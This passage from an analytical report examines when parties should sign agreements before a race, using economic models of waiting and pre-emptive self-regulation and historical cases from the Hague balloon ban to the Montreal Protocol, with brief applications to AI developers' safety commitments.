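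Developers waiting for talks on computing power would have a similar incentive to buy more chips now if they expected future limits to depend on how many each company already had. A company that expected a common safety standard might put off improving its own testing, in the hope of a weaker standard. No data show how large these effects would be among AI companies, but the parties may make the problem harder while they wait to negotiate.

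A long agreement reduces this problem, because a party that has already accepted its targets can invest without weakening its position in the next round of talks. But a longer agreement requires the parties to set targets further ahead, with less knowledge of what the right targets will be. Harstad treats the best length as a balance between these two problems.

### What a party gains by waiting

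The option value of waiting is what a party gains by keeping a decision open until it knows more. Suppose a safety rule is worth +4 if it is well aimed and −2 if it is not, and the two are equally likely. Signing now is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. A party that waits until it knows which is true can sign if the rule is well aimed and decline if it is not, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.

But the chance to agree may disappear first. If w is the chance that agreement becomes impossible in the meantime, waiting is worth 2(1 − w). It beats signing now if

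2(1 − w) > 1

which requires w to be below one half. With the invented hazard of 5 per cent a month from earlier sections, w would pass one half after about 13.5 months. Waiting a year for a good study would be worthwhile, but waiting two years would not.

The answer also depends on how likely the rule is to be well aimed. If the chance is 80 per cent, signing now is worth 2.8 and waiting is worth 3.2(1 − w), so waiting is better only if w is below 12.5 per cent. If the chance is below a third, signing now has a negative value and waiting is better whatever w is. Developers that agree about the risk of delay may therefore still disagree about when to sign, because they differ on how likely the rule is to be well aimed.

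The calculation leaves out any harm during the wait. If w is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 1.6. Signing now is then better if racing without a rule does damage worth more than 0.6 before the uncertainty is resolved. Much of this damage might fall on the public, and companies that ignored it would wait too long. A catastrophe during the wait would outweigh any benefit of choosing a better rule.

The comparison also assumes that waiting reveals whether the rule is good. If the evidence is correct only 80 per cent of the time, a party that follows it can expect 1.4 instead of 2, and waiting is better only if w is below about 29 per cent. Some evidence may never arrive unless somebody signs, since nobody can learn how well an audit works without carrying one out. Signing now is also less risky if the parties can drop a bad rule later, for instance under an escape clause. If that reduced the loss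 from a bad rule from 2 to 0.5, signing now would be worth 1.75, and waiting would be better only if w were below 12.5 per cent.

The biggest omission is that w may depend on what developers learn while they wait. The months of research and testing that show whether a rule works may also show which lab is ahead. If the leader then refuses to sign, as it does in the two-lab example, w is close to 1 and waiting is worth almost nothing. The argument for waiting is strongest when developers can study a rule without finding out which lab is ahead, or when the others can afford to pay the leader to join.

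Some historical evidence supports waiting. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper's study of international agreements to control the spread of disease. Cooper concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs were certain but the benefits were uncertain. Governments that disagreed about what caused an outbreak had little reason to accept one another's remedies. AI developers that disagree about the source of the danger may be in the same position, and early talks could fail even if none knew who would win.

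Governments can also use uncertainty as an excuse not to commit. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, President Bush cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. The European Commission acknowledged the uncertainty but argued that the evidence already justified urgent action, because delay could make climate change faster and eventually larger. Both were looking at much the same science, and Kolstad considers it unclear how much uncertainty influenced the American decision.

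With more than one party, each may also wait, hoping another will act first. Elsayyad and Morath (2013), in *Technology Transfers for Climate Change*, study two countries that can act now or act later with better information, although acting later costs more because some damage is irreversible. Both countries wait if little of the damage is irreversible, and both act early if much of it is. When the irreversible share is between these levels, one acts early and the other may follow later or leave the work to the first.

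Elsayyad and Morath also find that a country can sometimes get its partner to act sooner by sharing technology that makes acting cheaper. Similarly, a developer that wanted its rivals to commit sooner might share its testing tools. This would make an early promise cheaper for them to keep, even if no one yet knew who would win.

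## Do companies commit early to head off regulation?

Companies sometimes commit early because of a regulatory threat rather than what they could get from each other. A regulatory threat is the expectation that government will impose rules if companies do not act themselves. Economists have studied its effects mainly on pollution, and their models disagree about whether the public gains when companies act first.

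### The cheapest offer that stops a campaign

Getting a law passed takes its supporters time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that if an industry voluntarily cuts its pollution far enough, citizens who wanted a law no longer find it worth campaigning for one.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, model a simple version of this idea. An industry can cut pollution by an amount z at a cost of z², and each unit of cuts is worth 1 to an environmental group. The regulator maximizes z − z², so any law would require a cut of 0.5. The industry first makes a voluntary cut, V, and the group then decides whether to spend k on a campaign. If it does, the law passes with probability ρ. If the law fails, the voluntary cut stays in place.

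A campaign gives the group a chance ρ of raising the cut from V to 0.5. The group stays out if this is worth no more than the campaign costs:

ρ(0.5 − V) ≤ k

The smallest cut that keeps it out is therefore

V = 0.5 − k/ρ

The industry never offers a larger cut than this, because going further would cost it money without preventing anything more. The table shows its offers for a hypothetical campaign cost of 0.1.

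| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Industry's offer | Average cut if the industry offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

If the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the voluntary cut costs the industry 0.09, while waiting for the law would cost it 0.125 on average. The group gets a benefit of 0.3 from the voluntary cut, compared with an average of 0.15 from pursuing the law, after paying for its campaign, so both sides prefer the voluntary cut.

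People who suffer from the pollution but don't pay for the campaign care only about the size of the cut. They too are better off with the industry's offer when the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing. But when the law is certain to pass, or has only a 25 per cent chance, they would get a larger cut on average if the industry offered nothing and the group went ahead with its campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation and found that companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. Membership might also reflect local customers or employees who care about pollution, so the companies may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of a law.

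### When a law becomes less likely

In the table, halving the chance of a law from 50 to 25 per cent shrinks the offer by two-thirds. At 20 per cent the offer falls to zero, because a campaign is no longer worth its cost even if the industry does nothing.

These offers assume that both sides agree on how likely the law is. If the industry thinks the chance is 25 per cent and the group thinks it is 50, the industry offers 0.1. The group expects to gain 0.2 from a campaign that costs 0.1, so it campaigns anyway. An industry that decides too soon that the threat has passed can therefore bring on the campaign it wanted to avoid.

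Lyon and Maxwell treat the voluntary cut as an irreversible investment, such as a filter on a chimney. A promise about future conduct is easier to withdraw. Suppose a disaster raises the chance of a law to 50 per cent, the industry promises a cut of 0.3, and the group calls off its campaign. Two years later the public has lost interest and the chance has fallen to 20 per cent. The industry can now drop the promise without provoking a campaign, and the group has missed the period when a law was more likely. If the group foresees this, it should insist on something irreversible while the threat of a law is still strong.

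A weaker threat of regulation can lead an industry to offer more. If campaigning for a law costs the public only 0.05 and the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the industry would have to offer a cut of 0.4 to prevent the campaign. That would cost it 0.16, more than the 0.125 it expects to pay if it risks the law, so it offers nothing. If the chance drops to 15 per cent, a cut of 0.17 is enough to prevent the campaign, and making it costs the industry less than risking the law. The public is still worse off than when the chance was 50 per cent, because campaigning would then have won it an average cut of 0.25.

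Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action might come in two bursts as a law becomes more likely. The industry would act early, when a small step is enough, and again when the law is almost certain, but do little in between. A lull in voluntary action could then mean that a law has become more likely, although they offer this as an idea for further study and do not test it.

The industry may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost the group. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, which test offers in steps of 0.01, greater uncertainty about this cost raises the best offer from 0.32 to 0.37 when campaigns are expensive on average, because the industry offers a little more in case the group's cost turns out to be low. When campaigns are cheap on average, the same uncertainty lowers the best offer from 0.45 to 0.39.

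Companies sometimes act when no law seems near. Lyon and Maxwell mention 28 large companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent by 2006, while the Bush administration was rejecting mandatory limits. Fear of a law may not have been the reason, since Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary cuts, including fewer inspections, less exposure to liability and protection against boycotts.

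Governments can weaken the threat of regulation by offering a softer alternative. Thomas Lyon's magazine article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) describes how the Clinton administration gave up its proposed energy tax in 1993 after strong opposition and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes. An industry that expects such a programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself.

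### Bargaining with the regulator

In the models so far, the industry makes its offer without negotiating. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) instead models a regulator negotiating with a company, where legislation may follow if they don't agree. An earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), concludes that with a single company there is always a deal that leaves both better off. The deal generally becomes stricter as legislation becomes more likely.

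With the same costs and benefits as before, if legislation has a 50 per cent chance of passing when talks fail, the company's expected cost is 0.125. It will accept any cut up to about 0.35, the level at which the cut costs the same. The regulator expects a net benefit of 0.125 from legislation and could get the same benefit from a guaranteed cut of about 0.15. Both therefore prefer any cut between 0.15 and 0.35 to letting talks fail, and their bargaining power determines which one they agree on. If the chance of legislation falls to 25 per cent, the range drops to between 0.07 and 0.25.

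A regulator that acts in the public interest will not sign a deal worth less than it expects from legislation. The public therefore gains compared with a law that might not pass, but it may still get much less than it would from a law that was sure to pass. The public is worse off if the regulator accepts too little, perhaps to have a success to announce.

When a regulator deals with several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to satisfy it. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make a deal with the regulator less likely. The same problem would apply to joint pledges by AI companies to governments.

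A company can also weaken the regulator's position by acting before they negotiate a voluntary agreement. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who can make a law more likely by working for it, for instance by gathering evidence for legislators. Once a company has cut some of its pollution, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed.

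Suppose a regulator must put in effort worth p²/4 to give a law a chance p of passing. The regulator works until the chance is 50 per cent if the company has done nothing, but stops at 32 per cent if the company has already made a cut of 0.1. A regulator with all the bargaining power could negotiate a cut of 0.35 in the first case but only 0.29 in the second, so the early cut lowers the net benefit to the public from 0.229 to 0.208. If the regulator can only legislate, the same early cut raises the net benefit from 0.063 to 0.116, mainly because the cut remains if the law fails.

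Fleckinger and Glachant reach the same conclusion in general terms. Self-regulation helps the public when legislation is the regulator's only tool and hurts it when a negotiated deal follows. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, self-regulation makes no difference to the public. An early pledge is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the government would otherwise have done.

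### A leader that moves before the rule

Sometimes a rule is already coming, and a company can affect only its content. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) studies two companies that compete on quality, which could mean environmental performance. The government will set a minimum standard that both must meet.

The standard works well when the government moves first. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), both companies improve their products, lower their prices and sell more. Their profits fall because the products become more alike, which intensifies price competition. The leader therefore has a reason to want a lax standard, even though it could easily meet a strict one.

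If the leader can commit to a quality level before the government acts, the government sets a weaker standard and the public is worse off. One likely reason is that part of the benefit of a strict standard comes from the leader improving its product to stay ahead. Once the leader has committed, a strict standard can no longer bring about that improvement.

Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between a legislature ordering new rules and a regulator issuing them, because companies can use that time to commit. An AI developer might have a similar effect if it built its products around its own testing standard while a regulator was still drafting one. But their model has only two companies and assumes the regulator knows what quality costs. A regulator that doesn't know this can learn something useful from a company that commits first.

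### The European carmakers' pledge

In the mid-1990s, the European Commission wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. In 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, pledged only to reach an average of 140 grams by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level of roughly 186. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same pledge for 2009. The Commission accepted these pledges but kept the option of legislating if the carmakers failed.

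The carmakers missed their target. New cars sold in the EU averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut. The pledge set a target for the association as a whole but none for individual companies, and it carried no fines. A carmaker that sold heavier and more powerful cars could therefore leave the cuts to others, which is the free-riding that Segerson and Miceli describe.

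The Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and in 2009 the EU adopted a binding rule that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and faced fines for missing it. The average fell to about 127 grams by 2013, two years before the rule applied in full.

Emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008 and by more than 5 grams a year over the next five years. High fuel prices, the recession and national car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, so the law does not explain the whole difference. These figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and real driving widened from less than 10 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. Real emissions therefore fell more slowly than official ones, especially in the later years.

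The case fits the bargaining model fairly well, since the carmakers offered less than the regulator wanted and the threat of a law was real but distant. It doesn't establish that the pledge delayed the law, because governments of countries with large car industries might have blocked a binding rule in 1998 anyway. It is also unclear how much the pledge contributed to the improvement before 2008. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) raise this problem for voluntary pollution programmes generally, since companies may take credit for cuts they would have made regardless.

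### Responsible Care

A leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. According to Lyon's article in Regulation, the US chemical industry's association then found that Americans trusted the industry about as much as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, partly to regain public trust and partly to head off government intervention. Every member had to commit to the programme's principles and follow its codes of practice on health, safety and the environment.

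King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that US chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The whole industry became cleaner over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

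King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. At the time, the association did not require outside checks or expel members that ignored the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes. But companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for such differences. They still estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. A possible explanation is that managers had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, because an explosion is expensive for the company itself, whereas emissions mostly harm other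 people.

It is also uncertain whether Responsible Care headed off any laws. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollution and chemical accidents in 1990, two years after the programme began, but it did not overhaul the main US chemical safety law, passed in 1976, until 2016. Lobbying and party politics could explain that delay even if the programme had no effect.

### Better law lost, or protection sooner

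Critics say early pledges like these take the place of better laws. The carmakers missed their target, and Responsible Care's members cleaned up more slowly than their competitors, yet both industries could point to a programme whenever someone proposed a rule.

Defenders compare the pledges with what was politically possible. According to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* in *Resources*, voluntary programmes mostly cover pollutants that governments have not yet regulated and may struggle to get the legal authority to regulate. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that pre-emption is unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find a pledge too weak can still use the resources they have saved to campaign for a law. His argument is weaker if a law is possible only for a short time after a disaster.

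The length of the delay matters as much as the strength of the pledge. A voluntary cut of 0.3 that starts now and a compulsory cut of 0.5 that starts in four years produce the same total reduction after ten years. If the pledge delays the law by only a year or two, the public gets some protection early and loses little. If it prevents the law permanently, the public's net loss grows every year after the tenth.

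Early action can also give governments information that leads them to adopt stricter laws. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required a 50 per cent cut in production by 1999. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by that year. Governments took this as a sign that substitutes were affordable, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so it gained from a rule that was harder on its rivals.

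DuPont's interests happened to match the public's. Lyon notes that a government mainly concerned with a domestic company could respond to the same kind of signal with a rule that restricts competition and does little for the environment. Regulators learned less from the European carmakers' pledge, but to check on it, the EU began collecting data on new cars' emissions, which gave it a basis for a binding rule when the pledge failed.

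Governments can also reward companies for acting before a law exists. The Bush administration promised that companies that cut greenhouse gas emissions early would get credit if limits later became mandatory. The credits would be worth something only if a law passed, so companies that expected to earn them had a reason to support one. Alcoa, an aluminium company that had cut its emissions by 22.5 per cent since 1990, decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation and wanted the law to count past cuts. Lyon still expected the credits to work less well than an immediate cap on emissions, because companies could exaggerate what they would otherwise have emitted and claim credit for cuts they had planned anyway.

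## How did earlier agreements made ahead of a race turn out?

The table lists five cases in which states or scientists agreed on limits because they saw a race coming. One of them produced two treaties.

| Agreement | What the parties expected | What they fixed | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague balloon declaration, 1899 | Aircraft that could aim their bombs | No bombing from the air for five years | 25 states |
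| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A building race none could easily afford | Size and total tonnage of battleships | 5 states |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | A Moon landing and weapons in orbit | No territorial claims, no nuclear weapons in orbit | More than 110 states |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Mining on the Moon | A promise to share the benefits under later rules | 17 states today |
| Recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Rapid spread of a new laboratory technique | A pause on two kinds of experiment, then safety rules | Scientists in the field |
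| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss and new substitutes | CFC use halved by 1999 | About two dozen states at first, 198 parties today |

### Bombs from balloons

Russia asked the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899 to ban the dropping of bombs from balloons. William Hull recounts in *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908) that a subcommittee voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban. A week later Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, moved to limit it to five years. He was content to ban the balloons of the day because they drifted with the wind and carried few explosives. But he thought a steerable balloon might one day decide a battle quickly and so save lives, and he did not want to permanently ban a weapon nobody had yet seen. Russia proposed ten years instead but lost, and the conference unanimously adopted five. Crozier was defending the option value of waiting, described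 in the earlier section on uncertainty.

*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years* bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying once a non-party joined the war. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists 25 signatories, not including Britain, and dates the end of the ban to September 1905, five years after the first ratifications. Hull counts the five years from the signing, which puts the end in July 1904. By either count, the ban had lapsed before the Second Hague Conference met in 1907.

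By then airships could be steered. During the talks, delegates heard that a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour and that the French prime minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in another. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for five years, and Britain had the term extended to the end of a third peace conference. The vote was 29 to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, Germany and Russia voted against. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself towards some powers while it had to keep up with the others.

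The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* lists 27 states that signed the 1907 version, of which 15 ratified it. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that ratified it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), France was then the leading air power, Germany had a significant fleet of airships and Russia was quickly building one, while Britain and the United States had almost nothing. Britain's position had changed with its interests. It stayed out of the ban in 1899, when some of its soldiers hoped to try bombing from balloons, and supported it in 1907, when aircraft seemed to threaten its naval supremacy.

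The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force, but it has never applied to a war. Italy, which had accepted the first ban and refused the second, dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. All the main belligerents bombed enemy cities in the First World War. France, Germany and Russia had not joined the declaration, so it did not bind Britain either.

Another agreement from the same conference suggests that a permanent ban would have fared no better than the five-year one. In 1899 the delegates also banned shells for spreading poison gas, with no time limit. Every state present signed except Britain and the United States, and Britain joined in 1907. Both sides in the First World War used gas on a large scale from 1915.

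The conference also allows a rough check on how much timing matters, because the delegates considered several weapons within a few weeks. They banned balloon bombs and gas shells, which no army could yet use effectively. They could not agree to limit naval guns and armour, which the great powers were busy improving, or submarine torpedo boats, which several smaller states wanted for defence. These votes all came equally early, so timing cannot explain the different results. Military value is the most likely explanation. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference* lists the undeveloped state of aviation among the stated reasons for agreement in 1899. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find that across the history of arms control a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to restrain it, and that most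 successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets fits this pattern less well, because Britain was already making them and thought them useful. It passed perhaps because few other states expected to lose anything.

The failed ban did lead to a broader rule on bombardment. In 1907 France opposed renewing the ban and proposed instead that the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns should cover attacks "by any means whatsoever", and the conference agreed. That rule did not protect cities in either world war, but lawyers could build on it later when states negotiated the detailed rules on air attacks that they adopted in 1977.

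### Battleships

In 1921 the naval race had already begun, and governments feared its next stage. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they would struggle to pay for. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, some finished and some still under construction. One aim of the treaty, according to its preamble, was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

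The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting a smaller share because the Americans would have to cut their own fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and learned that it would settle for 60, so the United States could press for that figure without the usual risk of demanding too much.

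The treaty set no overall limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon began building many cruisers of about that size. The overall limits were left out partly to secure agreement. France had wanted twice the battleship quota it received, and the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept less. Negotiators in Geneva tried to agree on the missing limits in 1927 but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers.

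In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their cruisers and other smaller warships too. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, also barred these three countries, France and Italy from starting replacement battleships until the end of 1936, except for some tonnage that France and Italy were already entitled to build. But France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships, and the treaty enraged many Japanese naval officers, who wanted a larger share of the tonnage for Japan.

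The Washington treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and could end then only if a party gave two years' notice. According to UK Parliament treaty records, Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Time wrote that the whole world had long expected the notice, and called the treaty the first successful agreement to limit armaments on a world scale. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

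The battleship limits therefore held for about fourteen years, although everyone knew when they might end. By the backward reasoning described earlier, the parties should have lost interest in restraint well before then. They may have kept to the limits partly because 1936 was only the earliest possible end, and the treaty would have continued if nobody had given notice. Battleships also take years to build and are difficult to hide, so each country had a long time to respond if another broke the limits. Cheating was easier on a smaller scale, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit.

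It is harder to say how much the treaty saved. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, Britain had war debts, and Japan's navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, so some of the 66 ships might never have gone to sea even without the treaty. The United States, Britain, France and Japan had also just signed a separate pact about their possessions in the Pacific, which eased the rivalry behind the shipbuilding. The agreement ended because Japan no longer wanted the bargain that Katō had accepted, not because of a technical surprise. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933.

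### Two treaties for space

In January 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to land people on the Moon, and neither could be sure it would get there first. That month they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states from claiming the Moon as territory or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It came into force in October. American astronauts landed in July 1969 and planted a flag, but the United States did not claim any territory there.

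The ban on claims resembles a deal made before either side knows who will win. Each side gave up a prize it might have won in exchange for protection in case the other won it. The ban on weapons in orbit required little sacrifice because missiles on the ground were more accurate and easier to control, and both governments had already supported a United Nations resolution against orbital nuclear weapons in 1963. Even so, the Soviet Union tested the limits of the ban. From 1969 it deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the United States chose not to treat this as a breach. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

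The Moon Agreement of 1979 did much worse. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote, but it took until 1984 to get the five ratifications it needed. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal, which took effect in 2024, left 17 parties. The agreement makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties agree to set up an international system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

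An agreement can be made years before a competitive shock and still come too late for the parties to be unsure who will win. The Outer Space Treaty came two and a half years before the first crewed Moon landing. The Moon Agreement came decades before lunar mining, which still has not begun, yet fewer countries joined it. In 1979, when it was made, governments already had a fairly good idea of which countries would be able to mine first, because only the United States and the Soviet Union had ever brought back rock from the Moon.

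This explanation fits the theory, but the two treaties also differ in content. The Outer Space Treaty barred the leading states from doing things they had little wish to do. The Moon Agreement called on them to share future income with countries that had not paid for the missions, and American supporters of space settlement campaigned against it in Washington. The Outer Space Treaty also left open the hardest question, whether a company may own what it mines. The United States passed a law allowing this in 2015 and maintains that the law is consistent with the treaty. If negotiators had insisted on settling this question in 1967, fewer states might have joined. With only one treaty from each date, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their outcomes is due to timing and how much to content.

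### A pause in the laboratory

In 1973 researchers in California joined DNA from different sources and copied it inside bacteria. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to adopt. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a cell.

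There is no record of anyone breaking the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and researchers would continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but companies using their own money did not have to comply.

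The rules came under competitive pressure almost at once. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, opened in 1976, and several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977 one of these groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, committed a minor breach of the rules by using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results once they realised this, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier.

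The NIH issued much looser guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Scientists may have learned that the danger was small, or the NIH may have yielded to commercial and scientific pressure. The evidence for the first explanation is fairly good. The standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* turned out to be very poor at colonising people. In tests published in 1979, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into these bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. But the NIH also funded and promoted the research it was regulating, and it relaxed the rules just as investors were discovering biotechnology, so pressure probably played some part too.

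The absence of accidents proves little about whether the rules worked, because there would have been few accidents anyway if the danger was small. Asilomar is better evidence that people in a competitive field will accept a pause, though conditions there were favourable. The pause was short, the scientists who proposed it were among the leaders of the field, and most depended on a few public funders. They also had reason to fear harsher rules from outside. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of this work at Harvard and MIT, and members of Congress introduced several bills, none of which passed. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions as early as possible, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research.

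### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments took thirteen years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, but they still signed it before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica and before companies had good substitutes for most uses of CFCs.

The first terms were modest. Industrial countries had to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer. Parties could not buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement, which gave outsiders a reason to join. Parties also had to review the science at least every four years, starting in 1990. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for everyone without new ratifications, as long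 as the countries in favour accounted for at least half of consumption.

The parties soon used these powers. In 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They also set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, which helped to bring in China and India. The parties have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. UN-backed scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. However, emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after scientists published the measurements and the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

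The chemical companies' interests changed over time. DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation in the United States looked unlikely. By 1986 a lawsuit was pushing the American government towards national limits, which would have restricted American producers but not their European competitors. That September the American industry's lobby group endorsed international limits. After the signing, companies knew that CFC sales would shrink everywhere, so a substitute was worth developing. Progress on substitutes then made deeper cuts cheaper.

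Of the five cases, this one gives the most support to early signing, because the first agreement seems to have helped make a stronger one possible. But other factors also favored a stronger agreement. In March 1988 an international panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning and that CFCs were the probable cause. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making them. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which simplified the talks and the monitoring. The American government's own analysis found that the benefits of large cuts to Americans far outweighed the costs. The United States therefore had good reason to make those cuts even if others did less, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

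### What the cases can and cannot support

In each case, what happened after the expected change depended heavily on what the parties then stood to gain. The leading air powers refused to renew the balloon ban once aircraft were useful to them. Biologists relaxed their rules when the danger seemed smaller, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as substitutes became available. A chance to revise the terms could therefore weaken or strengthen an agreement. The Washington treaty is an example of how parties can also keep their promise and still compete in whatever it leaves out.

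These five episodes do not establish that signing early works. They were chosen because historians and lawyers have written a great deal about them, and people tend to write about agreements that achieved something or failed dramatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 groups sign early agreements and 10 succeed. If later writers cover 8 of the successes and 3 of the failures, 73 per cent of the agreements they cover will have succeeded, although the true rate is 25 per cent. The many attempts that never reached a signature are even harder to find. The 1899 proposal to limit naval guns, for example, is known mainly because the delegates kept minutes.

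Even a complete list of agreements could mislead, because parties may sign early when they have little at stake and keep their word for the same reason. Imagine that 80 per cent of low-stakes agreements succeed and 20 per cent of high-stakes ones do, regardless of when the parties sign. If 30 of 40 early agreements have low stakes, 26 of the 40 will succeed on average. If only 10 of 40 late agreements have low stakes, 14 will succeed. Early agreements would then succeed nearly twice as often, although timing made no difference. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such weapons in battle, may be a real example. Scharre and Lamberth say it has worked remarkably well, but few armies thought the weapon very useful.

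How successful these agreements look also depends on when they are judged. The Washington treaty was a success in 1930, when governments were extending it, but it was no longer in force by 1937. The balloon declaration looks like a complete failure in 1915 and somewhat less of one in 1977, when states adopted rules that came partly from the same debates.

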